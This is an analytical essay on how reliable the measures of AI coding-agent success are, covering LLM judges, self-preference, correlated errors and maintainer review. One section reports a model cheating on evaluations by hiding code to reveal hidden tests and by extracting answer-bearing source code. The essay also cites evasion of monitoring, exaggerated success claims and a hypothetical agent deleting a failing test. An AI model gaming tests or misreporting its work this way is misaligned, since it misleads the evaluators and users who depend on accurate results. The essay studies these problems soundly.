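Anthropic's statistical controls don't remove this bias, because a model also read the control variables from the transcript: the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and the user's occupation. In a footnote about managers, Anthropic argues that a wrong label might not matter much, since "perhaps acting like a manager confers greater success". That is reasonable, but the finding would then be about how users behave in the session rather than who they are, and some of that behaviour, such as confirming that the work is done, is part of how Anthropic measures success.

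The bias can also work in the opposite direction and hide some of the benefit of expertise, because a user who often corrects Claude looks more expert while her corrections add to the evidence of failure. People who understand a problem probably do get more from an agent. Each prompt in an expert-rated session set off about 12 actions, compared with five in a novice-rated one, and Anthropic counted those actions from the structure of the session without asking a judge whether it went well. So the ratings do track a real difference in how people work, but it is harder to say how much they track success.

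To test for shared-method bias, a judge could rate expertise from the user's opening message alone, before anything has gone right or wrong. Researchers could also ask a sample of users about their experience, or measure the outcome outside the transcript, for example by checking whether the code is still in use a month later. If the gap between novices and experts stayed the same under these conditions, shared-method bias would no longer be a serious explanation for it.

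### What maintainers think of code that passes its tests

Passing tests are probably the most persuasive of the hard signs. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers, the people in charge of a project, would accept code that passes. Four active maintainers from three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes. Five AI models had written them for real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tests people had checked by hand. Most of the patches had already passed those tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

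Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. In the terms used earlier for judges, this assumes the maintainers have a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. If they sometimes accepted bad patches, the agents' adjusted rates are too high.

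Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the automated tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, or 35 points below without the adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so the value of a passing test varies considerably by project.

Only some of the maintainers' reasons mean that the agent failed. Sometimes a patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests gave a false pass. In other cases the code worked but was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A developer who wants a script for one afternoon may not care about that and could fairly call the session a success, but someone who has to maintain the code for ten years could not. Anthropic's standard for good code includes both working and being easy to build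 on, and tests mostly check whether the code works.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more message, and better instructions might have prevented some of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest one in Anthropic's chart, so the gap may be smaller today. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included.

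An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), used harder tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of issues (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood. One model and 15 patches are too few for a precise estimate, but larger changes give an agent more opportunities to leave out something that no test covers.

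Tests can also check too little of the task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an audit of a coding benchmark in which human reviewers picked low-coverage tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a pipeline that used AI agents alongside reviewers did so for 4.1%. Somebody had chosen these tests to grade a particular task, unlike the invoice developer's 42 tests.

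### When the agent breaks the rules

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) found this in June when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

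There are three obvious ways to score such a run, and each gives a different time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It believed that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

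A plain success rate is less sensitive than a time horizon to how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes those runs. The strictest and most lenient scores cannot differ by more than the share of runs with cheating. A time horizon changes much more because it depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

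None of these treatments is simply correct. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. For a customer who asked for a working export, counting the run as a failure usually makes sense, because a way around the test is no use to her. Discarding the runs can also bias the success rate, because it tends to remove the tasks on which the model cheats most, and these may well be the ones it finds hardest.

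Ordinary sessions have the same problem, but they lack the written rules. Suppose one of the invoice developer's tests starts to fail and the agent deletes it. The developer never told the agent not to delete tests. The remaining 41 tests pass and the agent commits the change, so the transcript contains two hard signs of success. A judge might decide that the test was out of date, or that the agent had hidden a fault. Anthropic's published rule for verified success gives no guidance on such a case.

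Cheating may be uncommon in everyday use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. Neither is quite the same as cheating on a test, but if cheating is about as rare, the scoring rule would shift an overall success rate by only a couple of percentage points. The rule could matter much more for a success rate on only the hardest tasks, if agents cheat most on those, as they may have done in METR's tests.

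### What happens to the code afterwards

A merge alone doesn't prove that anyone checked an agent's work. It looks like better evidence than a commit because it brings the change into the main version of a project, and people tend to assume that somebody has read it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent pull requests that established projects merged in May and early June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, and half of the merged requests from OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes. The sample is small, and a developer may well read a change without recording a review.

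The programmers in SWE-chat use a logging tool that links each session to the commits that came out of it. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent had made to a file, in order, labelled each line by its origin, and compared the result with what the programmer committed. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces ten of them itself, and the programmer commits 60 of the remaining 90. The agent's coding efficiency is 60%, since 60 of the 100 lines it wrote reached the commit. Its code survival rate is 67%, or 60 of 90, because that measure excludes the lines it replaced itself.

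The actual figures were close to those in this example, at 59.4% and 65.4%. Most of the loss was code that people deleted before committing. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand to see whether the programmers had only moved the code, and in 92 of them no similar code reappeared in the commit. The figures cover the 47.7% of sessions for which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously.

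In the same dataset, the judge gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more. The two results can both be right, because a good session may include debugging code that nobody wanted to keep, and a session that fails completely may leave no record. Users also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts in Claude Code sessions, according to a classifier that agreed with human labels 79% of the time. A judge can evidently give a decent score to a session in which the user repeatedly corrected the agent and deleted a third of its code.

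The share of an agent's code that survives into the commit doesn't measure quality either. In vibe coding sessions, where agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines reached the commit, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents wrote better code in those sessions or people checked it less carefully, but their security results make the second explanation plausible. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines, against 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. A single rule, about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, produced a third of all the findings, and attackers can't exploit every risky pattern.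 Still, programmers kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where commits introduced the most of these problems per line.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Coding efficiency in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in the September version. Meanwhile, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to about 69%. Part of the rise may be due to better agents, and part to a different group of programmers with different habits.

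These survival figures also don't track changes made after the commit. If the invoice developer commits the export on Monday and rewrites it on Thursday, after her accountant complains, every line in Monday's commit still counts as having survived.

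## Self-preference: whether a model favours its own work

A Claude model that grades Claude Code may favour it. This is called self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own work, or its model family's, higher than equally good work by others. It is hard to establish that the work is equally good, and the same scores can also arise if the judge's own work is better, if the judge is lenient to everyone, or if it is guessing on problems it can't solve.

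### Why a win rate isn't enough

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 100 questions. On each question exactly one of the two answers is correct, and the judge picks its own 60 times.

A judge that picks its own answer on 60 of 100 questions has a win rate of 60%, but that figure can arise in different ways. Its own answer may have been correct on 60 questions, and it judged every question correctly. Or its own answer may have been correct on only 40, and it picked those plus 20 of its wrong answers because it favours its own writing. It may also have picked those 40 correctly, then guessed on another 40 where it couldn't tell which answer was correct, choosing its own wrong answer 20 times. An answer key identifies the 20 wrong choices but can't show whether they came from favouritism or guessing. Telling these apart requires checking how the judge treats other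 models' wrong answers to the same questions.

Leniency cancels out of a win rate, because a lenient judge is lenient to both sides. It matters when the judge scores one piece of work at a time. If a Claude judge passes 90% of Claude Code's sessions, it might pass 90% of any agent's sessions, so Claude Code's sessions alone can't show whether the judge favours Claude's work.

### Recognising one's own text

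Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave the best-known explanation of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models compare news summaries and found that self-preference correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But summaries have no answer key, and a strong model that prefers its own summary to a weak model's may be right to do so.

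A model can recognise its own work without a label. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias. Deleting the word "Claude" from a transcript would therefore probably do little to reduce self-preference.

Researchers haven't settled what leads a judge to favour its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) linked it more strongly to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

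### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short coding tasks, all of which a program can mark. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because the order can affect the verdict.

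Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. They also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own maths answer with another and exactly one was correct, it was right 97% of the times it chose its own. But it also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

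Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses all 96 plus three of its four wrong answers. Then 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 75% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues call choosing one's own wrong answer over a right one "harmful self-preference". For a success rate, the 86% is more worrying, because a false pass can only happen when the work has failed.

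### Favouritism or guessing

The 86% may still not be favouritism. A model that got a maths problem wrong often doesn't know how to solve it, which makes it a poor judge of anyone's answer to that problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested directly whether a judge favours its own work. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival answer was right, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked for a new verdict. A judge that favours its own work should choose its own wrong answer more often than the substitute.

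On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference, and it is based on just 20 questions. The 54% averages the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts, while the earlier 86% counts final choices, so the two aren't directly comparable. Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

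Results were worst on the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This reverses the original finding, but the test used only two judges and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

I would not apply the 90% figure to current Claude models.

 

The test mostly used older and smaller models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and the larger ones kept more of the bias. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. A substitute answer can also be wrong in a different and more obvious way than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent but less precise.

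A judge that can't follow the code and guesses that a broken export works inflates the success rate as much as one that passes the export out of favouritism. A judge from another developer should remove favouritism towards Claude, but it will reduce guessing only if it understands the work better.

Having the judge reason more before its verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the substitute answers as a baseline, found inconsistent effects, and self-preference seemed to rise in Qwen models.

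### Pairs of equal quality

Many tasks have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. The baseline was how often it chose one particular answer both times when neither answer was its own.

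LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points against its own work. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias either way.

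The method relies on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to pair answers of equal quality, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both models overrate Claude's style, Sonnet's answers were weaker than the ones they were paired with, and its apparent bias against itself was accurate grading. Only three of the 100 requests involved writing code.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. The method needs two answers to compare, so it wouldn't apply directly to judging a single coding session.

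Results from other studies are also mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which covers complaint handling, all four judges gave their largest advantage to their own model family, though GPT-5's was much smaller than the others'. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families.

### The difference-in-differences test

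With two judges from different developers, researchers can look for self-preference without an answer key or equal pairs. Here are invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Developer A's agents | Developer B's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's judge | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Developer B's judge | 4.8 | 4.4 |

A's judge scores A's agents 1 point higher than B's agents. This could be favouritism, but A's agents may well be better, since B's judge also scores them higher, by 0.4 points. A's judge is also more lenient with both groups, giving A's agents 1.2 points more than B's judge does and B's agents 0.6 points more. Neither better agents nor a generally lenient judge can explain the 0.6-point difference between these two gaps.

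To see why, suppose each score is the sum of the agents' quality (q), the judge's leniency (l) and a bonus for the judge's own family (b). Comparing two judges on the same agents removes the quality, and comparing the two gaps removes the leniency:

(l_A + b_A − l_B) − (l_A − l_B − b_B) = b_A + b_B

The result is the sum of the bonuses that the two judges give their own agents, so the test can detect favouritism but can't identify which judge it comes from. A result of 0.6 points could mean that A's judge favours its own agents by 0.6, that B's judge does, or that each does by 0.3.

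It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient to strong and weak agents. If A's judge spreads its scores more widely, it will give relatively high scores to strong agents, whoever made them. If A's agents happen to be the strong ones, this will look like self-preference.

### GAUGE: a Claude judge and a GPT judge

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) applied the test to customer-service agents. It examined a common way to choose between versions of an agent, in which one model plays the customer and another scores the conversation. The study's 25 agents, built on 14 models from six developers, handled simulated retail and airline customers in about 3,700 conversations. Checks of the database and of what the agent told the customer, nearly all automatic, established whether the agent had completed the task. Two Claude models and two GPT models then scored the service from 1 to 7, with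 access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions.

Subtracting GPT-5.5's scores from Claude Opus 4.8's gives a difference that is 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. The same comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gives 0.67 points. The Claude agents ran on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so no Claude judge scored its own work, and any favouritism was towards the Claude family.

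Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Opus's ranking was closer to the ranking by completed tasks, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5.

Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the 0.75 as inflation by the Opus judge. Their results for individual agents suggest that this may be only part of the story. The table gives average ranks among the 25 agents, with 1 as the best:

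| Ranked by | Six Claude agents | Three GPT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Opus 4.8 judge | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 10.5 | 2.0 |

Both judges ranked the three GPT agents highest, although two of them came seventh and ninth by completed tasks. Both also ranked the Claude agents lower than their task results would place them, and the gap was larger for GPT-5.5. Much of the 0.75 could therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents. The judges scored quality of service as well as completion, so a difference between their rankings and the task results isn't necessarily an error.

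Comparing ranks instead of scores also helps separate self-preference from the Claude agents' greater success. They completed about 78% of their tasks and the others about 51%, so a judge that spread its scores widely would have seemed to favour Claude. Ranks don't depend on that spread, and Opus still placed the Claude agents nearly three places higher than GPT-5.5 did.

An extra 0.75 points matters most when agents must meet a fixed threshold. If a company releases any agent that scores at least 5, an agent that should score 4.5 would get 5.25 and pass, even though the ranking hadn't changed. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore advise checking such thresholds with a judge from another model family.

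The overall ranking is good, but it is less reliable for agents with similar completion rates. When two agents' rates differed by less than ten points, Opus ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs, compared with 0.9% when the rates were further apart. Self-preference isn't the main reason, since the GPT judges did no better (30% and 39%). Averaging all four judges left the error at 31%, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong.

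The information a judge could see made a larger difference than its model family. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a conversation rated as satisfying was no more likely to have succeeded than average. One agent hit a step limit partway through every task and completed none of them, yet its average rating was 4.6 out of 7.

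Models had the same difficulty when they were given only the dialogue. In the full set of conversations, 40.2% failed. Among those that dialogue-only judges rated satisfactory, 32.7% had failed, compared with 20.0% for judges that were also given the goal and the agent's actions. These conversations were about customer service, not programming, but a Claude Code judge that relies on a user's thanks has much the same weakness.

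### Anthropic's next-step comparison

Anthropic checked for judge bias in its comparison of research next steps. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

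Across the 129 detours, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In the 127 control moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The control rules out a judge that nearly always prefers Claude's suggestions, since such a judge would have preferred them in the control too. It also limits how strong a milder bias could be. If the judge picks the model's suggestion regardless of merit in a fixed share of cases, that share can't be above 20%, because the models won only 20% of the control cases in total. At the full 20%, Mythos Preview would still be well ahead of Opus 4.5, winning 55% of the remaining detour cases on merit to Opus 4.5's 39%, instead of 64% to 51%.

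A judge may reject a poor Claude suggestion when the researcher's choice was clearly strong, yet still favour Claude when the two are about equally good. The control moments probably contain fewer of these close calls than the detours do, so they are a weak test for self-preference in such cases.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. At the detours, the judge could see that the researcher's choice had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. At the control moments, it could presumably see that the researcher's choice had gone well. A judge that looked only at these endings would favour the models at 100% of the detours and none of the control moments. The actual figures were 64% and 20%, so the judge didn't rely only on the endings, but hindsight could still have raised the first figure and lowered the second. The control can't remove that effect because the endings differ between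 the two sets.

Hindsight alone can't explain the rise from 51% to 64%, because both models faced the same 129 moments with the same endings. Mythos Preview may have made better suggestions, or it may have written in a way this judge prefers. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude was the judge, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the two models resembled it more closely. With only 129 moments, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

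Anthropic acknowledges that the detours don't allow a like-for-like comparison between models and people, and uses the researchers' choices to measure progress between models. To help interpret the 64%, a second researcher could suggest next steps at the same moments without seeing the endings. If those suggestions also won 64% of the time, Mythos Preview would have matched the second researcher, which is impressive but doesn't show better judgment than the original researchers. A judge from another developer could score the same suggestions to test for favouritism towards Claude.

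### A pass rate for one agent

A session success rate involves no comparison, but self-preference can still raise it if the judge overlooks more failures in familiar work.

Pombal and colleagues measured this with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Twelve models wrote solutions, and each then judged whether its own and the other models' code would pass particular tests. The researchers compared these judgements with the real test results. For each judge, they divided the share of failed tests that it wrongly marked as passed in its own code by the same share for code from unrelated models. General leniency raises both shares, so a ratio above 1 points to self-preference.

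The ratio of a model's false-pass rate on its own code to its rate on other models' code was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.15 for GPT-5, and close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because its false-pass rate on other models' code was low. That rate can't have been above 5%, because 20.15 times 5% is more than 100%.

A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared solutions within groups that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to assess. Sonnet's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still at least 7 in every group where it had failures to judge.

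Self-preference also varied greatly with the task. Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code here but disfavoured its own answers to everyday requests. GPT-5 had the strongest self-preference of the twelve judges on code and the weakest of the four on complaint handling. A judge's self-preference on chat answers is therefore a poor guide to its self-preference on coding sessions.

The effect on a pass rate depends on how many sessions fail. If f is the judge's false-pass rate for unrelated agents, r is the ratio and t is the true success rate, then

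points added by self-preference = (r − 1) × f × (1 − t)

If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unrelated agents' failures and has Sonnet's ratio of 1.78, self-preference adds 5.5 points to the measured success rate when 30% of sessions truly succeed, and 2.3 points when 70% do. With GPT-5's ratio and a false-pass rate of 1% for unrelated agents, it would add about 13 points when 30% truly succeed.

Constant self-preference, like any constant tendency to pass failures, makes progress look smaller than it is, so it can't explain why Claude Code's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76%. If the true rate had stayed at 26%, the judge could have produced that rise only by going from passing almost no failures to passing about 68% of them. Self-preference could account for a smaller part of the rise if Anthropic changed the judge during those months, or if newer agents write more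 like the judge than older ones did.

When correcting a single agent's success rate, it doesn't matter whether false passes come from leniency, guessing or self-preference, because only their total affects the rate. The cause becomes important when a judge scores several agents, as the Claude judge in SWE-chat did with Claude Code and its competitors. Suppose Claude Code and a rival each succeed in half their sessions, and the judge recognises 90% of each agent's successes. If it wrongly passes 10% of the rival's failures and 17.8% of Claude Code's, it will report success rates of 50% for the rival and 54% for Claude Code.

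## Correlated errors: when agent and judge make the same mistake

A judge with no bias towards Claude can still pass Claude's failures. In the invoice session, the developer asked for a working export button, and the agent took that to mean a button that exports the invoices on the current page. A judge that reads the request the same way will see that the code does this and pass it. It would pass the same code from any other agent, so a test for self-preference would not detect this error.

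Correlated errors are errors that two systems make on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict by chance. Say the agent misreads 300 of 1,000 requests and the judge misreads 200. If their errors are independent, the judge will misread about 60 of the 300 requests that the agent misread. If both misunderstand "export" in the same way, the judge might misread 180 of those 300 and only 20 of the other 700. The judge's overall error rate is the same, but most of its errors are now on requests that the agent also misread.

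Here is what that does to a success rate when 700 of 1,000 sessions truly succeeded and the judge passes 95% of the successes:

| | Judge misses 20% of failures | Judge misses 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 665 | 665 |
| False passes | 60 | 180 |
| Reported success rate | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Passed sessions that really failed | 8% | 21% |

A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which column they are in. Testing the judge on other material can also mislead, because a judge might catch 80% of the faults that people plant in code but only 40% of those its own model family tends to produce.

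### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

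Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and models with little in common could both choose it. But some pairs of models matched far more than others, so plausible wrong options can't fully explain the matches.

In a regression, models on Hugging Face matched 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models on Helm, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face.

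Models from different companies can also make similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They then tried single models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models. A model that marked its own answers this way would score 100%. A session judge is less crude because it reads the agent's work before deciding, but it still has to rely on what it knows.

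### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so plain agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

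This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance differently. It asks how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and m options per question,

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

For example, two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 52%. Both are right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and on 15 of those 20 they choose the same wrong answer. They agree on 75 questions, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.48. If they had chosen the same wrong answer on only 5 of the 20, CAPA would be about 0.27. Error consistency, an older measure, does not depend on which wrong answers the models chose, so it is 0.52 in both cases.

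A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options instead of its final choice, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as about half in agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. The researchers measured how similar each model was to each judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and may also resemble a capable judge more. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35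 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues call the higher marks that judges give to similar models "affinity bias", after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates who resemble them. Shared mistakes could produce this result without any favouritism. CAPA, the study's measure of similarity, rises when two models make the same mistakes, and a judge that makes the same mistake as an agent will mark the wrong answer correct whichever model wrote it. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

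In the same study, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, model judges will share more of the agents' mistakes just as developers come to rely on them more, because agents will have become too capable for people to check.

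### Newer judges

Those studies used older models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that each erred independently on 8% of pairs would both err on about 0.6%. These judges did so on roughly 5% of pairs, 7.7 times as often, so when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time.

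A shared developer made little difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between two leading models from different companies and 0.40 between two Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download). Similar ability seems to matter more than a shared developer on this test, though Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

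Errors in the answer key could explain part of the 0.56 correlation. If the recorded answer is wrong and all three judges are right, their correct answers count as three errors on the same pair. To test this, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used ten weaker judges that were wrong on over a third of pairs, and wrong labels matter much more for judges that rarely err. Wrong labels on 2% of the pairs could account for two fifths of the cases in which two strong judges were both marked wrong.

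Shared errors can also lower a score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, another type of judge. The language models made nearly all of the errors that the decision model made confidently, and both scored the work lower than human raters did. Possible reasons include reading the rubric too literally and rarely awarding its highest levels. Judges that score this way would fail work that should pass, so correlated errors alone don't show that a success rate is too high.

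### Why repeated votes help little

Asking the judge several times helps only to the extent that its misses are random. If a judge missed half of all failures at random, a second reading would catch half of those misses, leaving 25% of failures missed both times.

But suppose half the failures come from a misconception that the judge shares, and it misses 90% of those, while it misses 10% of the rest. It still misses half of all failures, but the share that two votes both miss is

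0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

With five votes, all five miss 30% of the failures, compared with 3% if the votes were independent.

These figures assume that a single vote against a session fails it, which also throws out good work. If the judge passes 95% of successes and its mistakes on them are random, only 77% of successes will pass five times in a row. A majority vote avoids that problem and makes the verdicts more reliable, but it doesn't make them more valid. A majority of five votes would miss 99% of the failures that rest on the shared misconception and 1% of the others, which is again half of all failures.

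A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into the number of independent votes whose average would be equally precise:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, r is 0.64, so two votes are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Adding more votes can never raise this above 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6.

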